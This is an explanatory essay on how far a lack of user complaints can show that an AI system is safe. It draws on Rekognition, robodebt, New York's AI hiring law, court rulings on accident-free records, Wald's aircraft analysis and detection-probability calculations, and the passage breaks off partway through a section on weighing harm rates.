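# Inferring AI safety from the absence of user complaints

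## What an absence of complaints can mean

People who build, sell or oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually want to know how much harm it does once the public is using it. Testing before release provides only some of the evidence, because people use a system in ways its developers did not foresee. Complaints are further evidence that is easy to collect, and a common argument is that if a system has been in use for years and hardly anyone has complained, it probably does little harm. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that a harm would lead to a complaint.

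Outsiders often have little besides complaints to go on. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) includes even the size of a system's user base among the facts that governments could start by requesting. By contrast, a company or a minister can quote a complaint count at a press conference.

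### Two quiet records

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, sells a facial recognition service called Rekognition. It compares a photograph of a face with a collection of others and returns possible matches, each with a confidence score. Police forces were among the customers, and investors, civil rights groups and hundreds of Amazon's own employees objected. CNN (2019) reported that AWS vice president Michael Punke answered the critics on 7 February 2019 in a blog post, *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. He wrote that in more than two years "we have not received a single report of misuse by law enforcement", and called this a "strong track record".

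Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, repeated the claim in an interview that September. Biometric Update's *AWS executive says no misuse of its face biometrics by police* quotes him as saying that in over two and a half years there had never been "any reported misuse". In remarks that The Daily Dot reprinted, he argued that the police had not abused the technology, so denying them access on the assumption that they would did not seem to him the right balance. In the same interview he said he did not think Amazon knew how many law enforcement agencies were using the tool.

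Neither man claimed that misuse was impossible. Punke's post supported national legislation, and Jassy told reporters on another occasion that people could do harm with such services "even though we haven't had a reported abuse case", according to Biometric Update's *Amazon executive defends facial recognition and says company advising government on regulations*. Still, both cited the lack of reports in the product's favour, and it is hard to see who would have reported misuse. An officer who misuses a search tool has no reason to tell the vendor. Someone the software wrongly matches to a suspect is not Amazon's customer and may never learn that anyone ran a search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups told Frontline, the documentary series that interviewed Jassy, that there was little transparency about how many police departments used the technology or what policies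 they followed.

Evidence of problems with Amazon's Rekognition came from people who looked for them. Menegus reported in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* that the only police client Amazon had acknowledged did not use the software in the way Amazon said it recommended. It is arguable whether that counts as misuse. ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* describes a test in which the software wrongly matched 28 politicians with arrest photographs. AWS maintained that outside testers had not used the service properly. The test shows that the software could return false matches, though not that any police force acted on one, and the politicians found out only because the testers published the result. Amazon suspended police use in June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, and extended the suspension indefinitely in May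 2021, according to an editorial note in Frontline's *Andy Jassy*.

Unlike Jassy, the Australian minister Christian Porter gave a denominator when he argued from a low number of complaints. At a press conference in January 2017, transcribed in *Centrelink Debt*, he defended a new system at the welfare agency Centrelink. The system compared the income that people had reported to Centrelink with the income on their tax records and sent a letter to anyone whose figures differed. Porter said that the agency had completed 169,000 reviews and received 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16 per cent, and he took this "tiny complaint rate" as part of the proof of an "overwhelming success". The system was simple automated data-matching, far from modern AI, but the same reasoning can be applied to AI.

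He also said that in 20 per cent of the reviews, the recipient explained the discrepancy and owed nothing. That is about 33,800 people who received a letter questioning their honesty or their arithmetic. Even if all 276 complaints had come from this group, fewer than one in a hundred of its members would have complained. An unneeded letter may be too small a harm to complain about, and the online form gave people another way to settle the matter. The low complaint rate is therefore evidence about people's willingness to complain at least as much as about the letters.

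The remaining 80 per cent matter more. Porter treated the debts the agency had raised as debts people owed. A journalist at the same press conference pointed out to him that the system divided yearly income into equal fortnights, although people earn and report unevenly. Someone who believed a wrong demand and paid it would have appeared in the minister's figures as a success. The scheme became known as robodebt and ended up before a royal commission. In *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a partisan speech, the politician Mary Doyle said that 2,397 people in her electorate alone had received illegal debt notices.

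The New Daily's *Government defends controversial Centrelink debt system as complaints continue* (2017) covered Porter's remarks on 3 January. Nine days later, its *Centrelink debt system a 'success'* (2017) quoted another minister, Alan Tudge, who said that 1.6 per cent of people with a debt notice had asked for a formal review. The tenfold gap between his figure and Porter's is only rough, because the two rates have different denominators, but it suggests that the size of a "complaint rate" depends on which expressions of disagreement an agency counts. Tudge added that the rate was much the same as under the old manual system. That comparison is a better argument than a low number alone, but it works only if people who received a wrong demand were about as likely to challenge it under both systems.

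### From harm to complaint

Three terms help describe what both arguments left out. A *complaint channel* is any route by which a person affected by an AI system can report a harm to someone responsible, whether the developer, the deployer or a public authority. Channels range from a thumbs-down button to a regulator's form. *Silence* is the absence of complaints about a given kind of harm over a stated period and amount of use. *Exposure*, written N, is that amount of use, measured as the number of conversations, decisions or searches in which the harm could have occurred. Porter knew his exposure, but Jassy, by his own account, probably did not even know how many agencies were searching.

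The *harm rate*, h, is the probability that one use causes a particular harm. A facial recognition service has one harm rate for false matches and a different one for leaked photographs, and an absence of complaints about leaks is not evidence about the rate of false matches.

These quantities are inputs to a *safety argument*, a structured case that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers call the full written version a safety case. A safety argument consists of claims, evidence for the claims, and assumptions that connect the two. In Porter's remarks, the claim was that the system treated people fairly, and the evidence was 276 complaints in 169,000 reviews. He did not state the assumption, which was that most people the system had wronged would have complained.

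For that assumption to hold, three things have to happen after a harm. The affected person has to realise that something harmful has happened; the chance of this is the noticing probability, p_n. Having noticed, the person has to trace the harm to the AI system, with attribution probability p_a. And having done both, the person has to file a complaint that somebody receives and records, with reporting probability p_r. The product of the three is the *detection probability*:

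d = p_n × p_a × p_r

Each factor applies only to the people who got through the previous step, so we can multiply them without further assumptions. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the people harmed notice, half of those trace the harm to the system, and one in ten of those complain on the record. Then d is 0.025, and 39 in 40 harms produce no recorded complaint. If any factor is zero, so is d. A short list of complaints can therefore come from a low harm rate, little exposure or a low detection probability, and we can't tell which from its length alone.

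Users don't notice harm that looks like ordinary help. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a housing benefit. It tells her, fluently but wrongly, that she doesn't, so she never applies. She doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, and she may even give the answer a good rating.

A rejected job applicant knows he did not get the job, but he does not know that software ranked his application near the bottom, so he blames his CV or the competition. Job-seekers are "none the wiser", as one interviewee said in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, because they see only a rejection or get no reply.

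New York City tried to fix this problem by law. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must commission a yearly audit that compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of it, and tell candidates that they are using such a tool. The notice to candidates is the part that could raise p_a, but few applicants seem to have seen one. The legal news service Law360 cites a Cornell study of 391 employers, of whom 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. The others may not all have been breaking the law, since some may not have used such a tool, and employers who could claim some human involvement in hiring treated themselves as exempt.

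Meanwhile, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received no complaints. According to NYSSCPA (2024), its spokesman said that complaints drive enforcement. So the people best placed to trigger enforcement were applicants, most of whom had no way of knowing that the law applied to them.

Reporting can fail because a user doesn't complain or because the complaint doesn't reach the right office. A user who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may see that it made up a clause but not report it, because complaining would take five minutes and gain him nothing. When the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, in December 2025, the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*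 (2026), a law firm's summary for its clients, reports that 75 per cent of those calls never reached the department responsible for enforcement. If real complaints failed to get through at the same rate, the department would have received only a quarter of those made through the hotline.

The auditors also checked companies' compliance themselves. The department had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper. These were defects in paperwork, and they don't show how many applicants an algorithm treated unfairly. But a regulator could have found them on public websites without receiving a complaint.

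### People who are affected but do not use the system

In the hiring example, the user of the software is the employer. The applicant has no account with the vendor, sees no feedback button and hasn't agreed to any terms of service. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses "affected population" for everyone whose experience matters in judging a system, which is often a wider group than the users. For ChatGPT, it can include users' loved ones. For software that writes up a doctor's appointments, it includes the patients, and for a bank's lending algorithm, it is the loan applicants.

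Facial recognition cameras are an extreme case of the gap between an AI system's users and the people it affects. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, says the police, who are the users in this case, scanned the faces of over 3 million people in London in one year. In a letter about the facial recognition feature on Amazon's Ring doorbells, US senator Edward Markey objected that homeowners choose whether to switch it on, while passers-by get no notice and no chance to refuse. Few passers-by will complain about a scan they do not know took place.

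A vendor who hears only from customers hears mainly from people with little to complain about, such as an employer who got a shortlist or a homeowner who got an alert. Their silence is some evidence that the product works for them, but hardly any evidence about how it affects the people it is used on.

It also matters who runs the channel. Dai and colleagues note that it may be the company that operates the system, an organisation that uses it (such as a hospital), or an outside body such as a regulator or a charity. One of these may receive no complaints while another receives many. Stein and colleagues mention an ombudsman to whom citizens could report AI harms, which would at least give non-users a place to report them. It would make people who already knew what had happened to them more likely to report it, but would do little to help people notice harms or attribute them to AI.

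### Two opposite mistakes

Porter mistakenly treated the small number of complaints as proof of success. He didn't ask how many complaints there would have been if the system had been getting things badly wrong.

Complaint records are still useful evidence, even though many harms go unreported. A former official of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, told the royal commission that a dramatic jump in complaints had triggered its Robodebt investigation (InDaily, *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog*, 2023). The resulting report identified several flaws, but it did not call the income averaging unlawful, and the government later cited the report to defend the scheme. In April 2025, users' posts on social media alerted OpenAI to a faulty ChatGPT update, which the company withdrew. If a surge of complaints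 is a reason to suspect trouble, then the lack of one is some reason, perhaps a very slight one, to suspect less.

An absence of complaints is better evidence against some kinds of harm than others. Dai and colleagues describe the ChatGPT fault as easy to catch because it seemed to affect every sort of user, and anyone could post a funny or alarming example. They point out that many serious flaws affect only a small share of users and make poor material for a popular post. A single product can have both sorts of fault. If a hiring website crashes whenever applicants upload a CV, they will notice, know whose website it is and write in, because they want the job. A month without such messages is therefore decent evidence that uploads work. But a month would probably pass without complaints even if the website ranked older applicants lower than it should.

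## When silence counts as evidence, and how survivorship misleads

Scholars call it an *argument from silence* when someone concludes that an event did not happen because no document mentions it. If no chronicle records a famine in a given year, there may have been no famine, but the chronicler may also have lived too far away to hear of it, or a fire may have destroyed the page. A company makes the same argument when it concludes that its product is harmless because no users have complained.

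In their *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos pointed out that the argument from silence rests on an unstated premise that if the event had happened, some document would mention it. This premise is usually false, since people never wrote down most of what happened, and much of what they did write has disappeared. Langlois and Seignobos therefore accepted the argument in only two situations. In the first, the writer meant to record every fact of a certain kind and knew all of them. The Roman historian Tacitus set out to list the peoples of Germany, so they were willing to conclude that a people missing from his list did not exist at the time. In the second, the fact is so striking that the writer would have known it and could hardly have left it out. Gregory of Tours described the lives of the Frankish kings, and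 he could not have done so without mentioning regular assemblies of the Frankish people, if there had been any.

A complaint inbox holds only what people chose to send, so it is unlike Tacitus's list and at best resembles Gregory's history. A quiet inbox is evidence against harms so striking that the people who suffered them would almost certainly have complained, as applicants would if a hiring website kept crashing.

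Langlois and Seignobos described historians who find no documents about officials abusing their power or peasants complaining, and conclude that nobody was suffering. They traced the myth of the "good old times" to this conclusion, which was mistaken because the authorities had kept the complaints of the lower classes out of the record.

Brooks, who also writes on historical documents, uses the term "artificial silence" for gaps that people create by suppressing information early on or removing it later. He adds that loyalty keeps criticism of superiors out of reports. In a company, a support worker might leave an awkward complaint out of the weekly summary, and a customer might withdraw one as part of a settlement.

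### Five conditions for "I would have heard"

People also use silence as evidence about the present. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. If that were true, the friend said, he would have heard about it by now. Poverty had fallen, but the news had given the decline little attention. Goldberg thinks such reasoning can sometimes be sound, though. A fan who worries that her team will trade its star player can reasonably take a lack of news as a sign that it hasn't yet.

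The friend's phrase is almost the same as the title of a chapter by Goldberg (2011), *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. His book *Relying on Others* (2010) sets out five conditions that together make this reasoning reliable. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his names for them: source existence, reliable coverage, sufficient interval, silence and receptivity. We can apply these conditions to a complaint channel at an imaginary hospital, where software drafts the letters that tell patients how much of a medicine to take. After a year, a manager says that if the letters had contained wrong doses, she would have heard.

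*Source existence* means that somebody gathers the relevant information. The hospital has a complaints office, so the manager passes this test. The vendor of a hiring tool might fail it if rejected applicants have no way to contact the vendor.

*Reliable coverage* means that the source would detect a wrong dose if there were one. For a complaint channel, this means a high detection probability, d. A complaint record is more likely to fail this condition than any other. For example, a patient who feels dizzy for a month and blames her age will not write to anyone.

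A *sufficient interval* is enough time for harm to appear and be reported. Some wrong doses make people ill the same night, and others damage their kidneys over ten years. The manager's year without complaints is evidence against the first kind of error, but it is almost no evidence about the second.

The *silence* condition requires that the source really has reported nothing, and whether it is met depends on what the manager counts. Patients may have phoned the ward or grumbled to a pharmacist, so a manager who looks only at written complaints may find none while the pharmacist has a drawer full of corrected letters. Similarly, the two ministers who defended robodebt arrived at very different rates partly because they counted different things.

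*Receptivity* means that a report would reach the person drawing the conclusion. The complaints office could have thirty letters about doses, none of which the manager has read. In New York, most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools never reached the regulator.

Pedersen and Kallestrup merge the first three conditions into one, which they call the epistemic coverage condition. Goldberg wrote about sources that investigate and report, as a journalist does. Pedersen and Kallestrup write instead about sources that *track* whether something is so and make the evidence available, because they want to include sources such as eyesight. Their wording suits complaint channels better, since an inbox doesn't investigate anything, and whether it tracks harm depends entirely on the people who might write to it.

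They also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence has to spread beyond whoever first has it. A national news agency may rely on a global one, which relies on a reporter in the field. Likewise, a patient's complaint about a wrong dose may have to pass through a receptionist, the complaints office and the manager before it reaches the vendor. The vendor is at the end of the longest chain, and vendors often announce that they have had no complaints.

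How much silence can prove depends on the quality of this coverage. Pedersen and Kallestrup argue that if coverage is good enough, having no evidence that would justify believing a claim is enough to justify believing that the claim is false. Their standard for good coverage is demanding, since for a high proportion of the claims in question, the listener must have evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. The complaint channel in the previous section's hypothetical example falls far short of this standard, because 39 in 40 harms produced no recorded complaint.

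The manager also needs a reason to trust the complaints office other than its silence. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, says that we can gain knowledge from our own ignorance if we know independently that we would have known had things been otherwise. If the manager trusts the office because she has never heard of it missing an error, her reasoning is circular, since it assumes that she would have heard. A pharmacist's check of a few hundred letters would give her independent evidence.

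Goldberg's conditions separate good cases from bad ones, but many cases fall in between. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), treats the matter as one of degree. He compares the probability of the silence under two rival hypotheses. The silence favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For example, intermediate forms between two species existed only if the species share an ancestor, so a failed search for fossils of those forms favours separate origins. It may do so only slightly, because few animals leave fossils and people find few of those. On this view, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong whenever a search had any chance of success, though the evidence is often very weak.

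Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so wide that any fish of ten inches or less would escape. Every fish in the net will be longer than ten inches whether or not the lake has smaller ones, so the catch is no evidence about whether it does. Likewise, when d is zero for some harm, a lack of complaints about that harm is no evidence about whether it has occurred.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, criticises the view that missing evidence counts when scientists strongly expected to find it. He says researchers who study the Earth's distant past use missing evidence all the time, although they seldom expect to find any. He thinks they are right to do so because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. Sober's comparison is consistent with part of this, since it allows missing evidence to count weakly when expectations are low.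 Still, Brewer's account suggests that a lack of complaints is a good reason to find out why there are none.

In practice, people more often use a lack of complaints to end a discussion. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of a theory by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, in which people become entitled to close a question by arguing it out. Hundleby places "I would have heard" at the edge of this theory because it involves so little exchange between the two sides. When a vendor says there have been no complaints, the people who might have disagreed are usually absent from the discussion.

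### Accident-free years in court

When an injured person sues a manufacturer over a dangerous design, the manufacturer often wants to tell the jury that nobody else has had an accident. American courts have therefore had to decide when such a record counts as evidence. Smith (2005), writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, set out the test in *Forrest v. Beloit Corporation*.

In November 1999, Paul Forrest, a paper mill worker, was feeding paper into a machine called a Gloss Calender after a jam when its rollers pulled in his arm. He sued the maker, Beloit. At the trial, Beloit's lawyer questioned two mill employees, who had worked there for 17 and 35 years. Neither knew of a similar accident on the machine. In his closing speech, the lawyer told the jury that Forrest's was "the only accident we know of, in thirty-six years". The jury found for Beloit.

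The appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury should not have heard that testimony. Smith found that most courts had admitted evidence of an accident-free record only if the manufacturer established three things. An AI developer could use the same three as a checklist. *Similarity* means the record concerns substantially identical products, used in similar circumstances. *Breadth* means the court knows how many units the manufacturer sold and how much they were used. *Awareness* means the manufacturer would probably have known about any accidents.

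Beloit had sold Gloss Calenders to many customers over several decades, but its former chief engineer, George Wong, admitted that he knew of no company records of safety complaints or past accidents. Brody and Marshall could speak only about one machine in one mill, and Smith wrote that the court had no idea whether the other machines had injured anyone. Forrest could only speculate about other mills, largely because Beloit had kept no records, while Beloit could point to two men with decades of experience. Federal courts may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and Smith held that this evidence met that test.

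Marshall's 35 years were even weaker evidence than they seemed. Samuel Alito, then a judge on the same court, agreed with the result and examined Marshall's testimony. Nobody had asked Marshall whether he would have known about accidents that happened while he was away. The lawyer had also asked about other people's accidents only if a hand had gone through the machine. AWS's statement about Rekognition was similarly narrow, since "misuse" would not cover a false match by an officer who followed every rule.

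Smith took four general concerns about accident-free records from an Arizona case, *Jones v. Pak-Mor Mfg. Co* (Feldman, 1985). Jerry Jones was on his third day as a rubbish collector, riding on the running board of a refuse truck, when the driver took a sharp curve in an alley and the vehicle trapped him against a fence. The manufacturer, Pak-Mor, said it had sold thousands of machines with the same design since 1947. Its president was ready to testify that it had received no reports of similar injuries.

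The most basic of the four concerns is that accidents may have happened without the witness knowing. Another is unfairness, because the injured person can rebut a general claim of safety only by finding particular earlier accidents, which may be impossible if the manufacturer kept no records. The court also pointed out that somebody has to be the first victim. Feldman gave the example of an open hole in a sidewalk, where a lack of earlier falls shows only that the plaintiff was the first to fall in. Lastly, a record of accidents leaves out near misses. Smith added that people who escape injury by luck may never realise they were in danger. In the hospital example, each wrong dose a pharmacist catches is a near miss, and the complaints office will hear about few of them.

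Feldman also distinguished between accidents and claims. Injured workers might have applied for workers' compensation without ever contacting Pak-Mor, or might have done nothing. There was evidence of at least one earlier accident, which Pak-Mor tried to distinguish from Jones's. Pak-Mor had first said that there were no similar accidents, then that there were "relatively few". Feldman thought that a company could show that it would have known about accidents, for example by having a department that tracked them, surveying its customers, using government data, or arranging for its insurers and distributors to encourage and investigate reports. Without something like this, he wrote, testimony that "we have never heard of any accidents" has very little value as proof.

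Feldman still thought accident-free records could be useful evidence, so he abolished an Arizona rule that let judges admit evidence of earlier accidents but never evidence that there had been none. He quoted a legal treatise that called it perverse to tell a jury about one or two other people who tripped on a staircase while withholding the fact that a thousand more walked down it safely. He also worried that a company would have less reason to keep a good safety record if it could never use one in court. Pak-Mor still lost because it offered nothing to suggest that it would have known about accidents if they had happened.

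Other manufacturers have succeeded, and Smith lists several cases. One court admitted evidence about a feature that Honda had put in nearly 1.9 million cars over eight years. Another admitted the record of more than 100,000 identical ladders, where the company's log of claims showed no earlier accidents. Other cases involved 4,000 satellite dishes and about 200 units of a design that dated from the 1950s. The smallest number was 87 products sold over fifteen years, which was enough because the company's president testified that he would have heard of any accidents or claims. By contrast, an appeals court held that a trial court should have excluded a record of 45 units because nobody knew how similar they were to the product in question.

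These courts were deciding what a jury could hear, which requires less evidence than deciding that a product is safe. Eighty-seven units could easily have a rare and serious defect that never became apparent in fifteen years, and a company president may be wrong about what would reach him. Similarity is also harder to establish for AI than for ladders. If a developer updates its chatbot every month, two years without complaints cover 24 versions of the product, and the current one may have been in use for only a few weeks.

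### The aircraft that came back

The witnesses in the paper mill could still be questioned, but sometimes the harm removes the people who could have reported it. *Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only the cases that remain visible when what we are studying affects which cases remain. The standard example comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of military aircraft from the damage to those that returned.

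In the popular story, officers want to put armour where the returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to put it where there are none, because planes hit there never came back. His 1943 memoranda are more useful than the story because they show what he had to assume. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego reproduce his method in *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability* (1984).

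In Wald's numerical example, 380 of 400 planes return. Of those, 320 have no damage, and the other 60 have taken between one and five hits each, 102 in total. None of those 102 hits brought down a plane, so anyone who looked only at the returning planes might conclude that hits were harmless.

To do better, Wald needed to say something about the 20 missing planes. He assumed that enemy hits had brought down all of them, that no plane had taken more than five hits, and that a plane had the same probability, q, of surviving each hit, however many it had already taken. If so, the 32 planes that came back with one hit are a fraction q of all those that took one hit, and the 20 that came back with two hits are a fraction q² of all those that took two. Dividing by these fractions gives the number of planes that originally took each number of hits. The total must be 80, since 80 of the 400 planes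 did not come home undamaged:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80

The solution is q ≈ 0.851, so each hit had about a 15 per cent chance of bringing down the plane. We can then reconstruct the missing aircraft:

| Hits taken | Planes that returned | Estimated planes that took this many hits | Estimated losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
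| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 380 | 400 | 20 |

The last two columns depend on the assumptions. If all 20 missing planes instead crashed because of engine trouble, without being hit, then every plane that was hit came home, and hits were harmless. If all 20 took exactly one hit, then 20 of the 52 planes that took one hit were lost, and a single hit had a 38 per cent chance of being fatal. The same 380 planes would have returned in each case, so inspecting them could not tell us which assumption was right.

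Deciding where to put armour requires another assumption, about where enemy fire lands, because a shortage of holes in the engines is informative only if we have some idea of how many to expect. Suppose, hypothetically, that the engines make up a quarter of the target and that hits land evenly, but only a sixth of the hits on returning planes are on the engines. Given an overall chance of surviving a hit of 0.851, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.851 × (1/6) ÷ (1/4), or about 0.57. Engine hits are therefore fatal 43 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for hits in general.

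A developer that wants to learn from its users has less to work with than Wald, who knew that 20 planes were missing and could make a good guess at why. The developer can count unused accounts, but people abandon a chatbot because they are bored or have found a cheaper one, as well as because it gave them terrible advice, so it has to assume how many left for each reason. For people who never had an account, such as job applicants ranked by an employer's software, it doesn't even have a count of how many are missing.

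In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls what is missing from such records "silent evidence". He retells a story from Cicero about Diagoras, who did not believe in the gods. When someone showed him pictures of worshippers who had prayed and then survived a shipwreck, Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had prayed and then drowned. Customer testimonials have the same defect. A person whose health improved after she followed a chatbot's advice may write a grateful review, but a person who died after following it can't write one.

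At the extreme, a catastrophe could leave nobody to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), argue that this distorts estimates of the risk of human extinction, because we can only look back on a history that we survived. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, it leaves no observers with probability Q. Observers who exist afterwards will then find the catastrophe in their past with probability

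P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.9, this comes to about 0.09. A disaster with a 50% chance of happening would appear in only one in eleven of the histories that leave anyone alive to study them. As Q approaches 1, the disaster appears in fewer of those histories, so the past looks safer.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the historical record does not mislead us about extinction in the way survivorship bias would. The disagreement is about what people should conclude from their own existence, so it doesn't affect complaint records. The survival of a regulator who counts complaints about a chatbot doesn't depend on what happens to its users, just as Wald's didn't depend on the planes returning, but ordinary survivorship bias can still mislead her.

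### Users who leave

Harm can remove people from a complaint record without killing them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. Exit makes voice less likely, since people with somewhere better to go have less reason to stay and complain.

Hirschman developed the idea after he saw how badly the Nigerian railways competed with lorries, even for carrying peanuts over hundreds of miles. Competition did not force the railways to improve, because public money protected them from the full cost of losing customers, and the customers who left were the ones who would have made the most trouble if they had stayed. Those who remained put up with the service.

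A user of a free chatbot can leave by closing a tab. The developer might see its user numbers fall, but it can't tell from that what went wrong. Hirschman thought loyalty made people more inclined to stay and speak up, so a developer may hear mostly from users who like the product enough to want it fixed. By contrast, someone with a robodebt letter could not switch to another welfare agency, so she could only challenge the debt or accept it. Silence from people like her is also hard to interpret, because they may be afraid of an agency that pays their rent.

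A small hypothetical example shows how much departures can matter. Suppose that an AI companion app seriously harms 100 of its users. Eighty of them either leave in disgust or become too ill to report anything, and 10 per cent of the remaining 20 complain. The developer receives

100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 complaints.

If all 100 had stayed and been able to report, the same 10 per cent rate would have produced 10 complaints instead of 2. A developer who knows that only one in ten of its users complains, and multiplies accordingly, would still estimate 20 victims, a fifth of the real number. A survey of current users wouldn't correct the estimate, because it would miss the same 80 people.

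The example assumes that those who remain are no more likely to complain than anyone else, which may be wrong because a serious injury gives people a stronger reason to complain. But the developer would receive 10 complaints only if half of the remaining 20 complained. Relatives and lawyers who know about the app can also complain on behalf of people who no longer can. A death that a family traces to a chatbot may attract far more attention than a minor fault, but a slow decline that nobody connects with the app will probably attract none.

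The worst harms can therefore produce the fewest complaints. Suppose the same app also repeats itself, which annoys another 100 users but drives none of them away. If 10 per cent of them complain, the developer receives ten complaints about the repetition and two about the serious harm. A team that ranks problems by number of complaints will fix the repetition first.

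## Calculating what a complaint-free record shows

Anyone who can estimate the detection probability can calculate how much evidence of safety a complaint-free record provides. For example, a chatbot that tells people whether two medicines are safe to take together might have a million such conversations in a year, so N = 1,000,000. The harm here is that the chatbot wrongly approves a combination and the person who takes it becomes ill.

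Suppose that one in five of the people harmed realise that the medicines made them ill, so p_n = 0.2. Half of those trace the mistake to the chatbot, while the others blame a doctor or a pharmacist, so p_a = 0.5. One in twenty of the people who blame the chatbot complain on the record, so p_r = 0.05. Multiplying the three gives d = 0.005. Out of 1,000 people harmed, 200 realise it, 100 blame the chatbot and five complain. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose also that nobody complains during the year.

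### How probable the silence was

A conversation leads to a complaint only if it causes the harm and the harm then produces a complaint, which has probability hd. So it leads to no complaint with probability 1 − hd. If the conversations are independent and all alike, the probability that none of the N conversations leads to a complaint is

(1 − hd)^N ≈ e^(−Nhd)

where e is about 2.718. The approximation is very close when hd is small. Nhd is the number of complaints we should expect, so silence is likely if we expect far fewer than one and very unlikely if we expect ten.

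Engineers use the same algebra for software that must not fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) gives the probability that a program gets through n inputs without a failure as (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of failure on each input. The complaint formula replaces p with hd because a complaint record shows only the failures that people report.

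To get a limit on the harm rate, we can ask how large h could be before a silent year became surprising. Statisticians often draw the line at a probability of 5 per cent. Setting e^(−Nhd) equal to 0.05 gives Nhd ≈ 3, so

h = 3/(Nd)

This value of h is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the harm rate. If the true rate were higher, a year without complaints would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. For a 99 per cent bound, we replace the 3 with 4.6.

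When people report every harm, d is 1 and the bound is 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a medical journal in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of their examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Radiologists give patients a contrast agent before a scan, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The new agent may well be safer, but 167 patients are too few to show it, because even with the old agent there was a 78 per cent chance that none of them would react.

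In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications. The rule is a good approximation when there are more than about 30 patients.

A surgeon usually finds out if a patient dies on the operating table, so it is reasonable for her to treat d as close to 1. The chatbot's developer can't do that. If everyone harmed had complained, a silent year would give a bound of 3 harms per million conversations. With d = 0.005, the bound is

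3/(1,000,000 × 0.005) = 0.0006,

or 600 per million. At that rate the chatbot would have harmed 600 people during the year, and we would expect only three of them to complain. Another way to see this is that Nd is 5,000. The silent million gives the same bound as 5,000 conversations that a pharmacist followed up one by one without finding any harm.

N should include only the uses in which the harm could have occurred. If only 20,000 of the chatbot's million conversations are about combining medicines, the bound becomes 3 per cent of those conversations. A company that uses its total number of users as N makes its record look better than it is.

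The 95 per cent bound means that the absence of complaints would have had a 5 per cent chance if h were 600 per million. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that h is below 600 per million, because that also depends on how plausible different harm rates were before the year began. Astone and D'Agostini (1999), in *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, warn fellow physicists about this kind of mistake. In their example, a pair of gravitational wave detectors records 130 coincidences when noise alone would produce 100 on average. Noise has only a 0.06 per cent chance of producing exactly 130, but it doesn't follow that there is a 99.94 per cent chance of a real signal.

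### Weighing two harm rates

We can use Sober's comparison of rival hypotheses to work out how strongly the absence of complaints favours one harm rate over another, then combine the result with what we believed beforehand. Suppose the developer thinks the chatbot harms either one person in every 10,000 conversations or one in every million, and considers the two rates equally likely.

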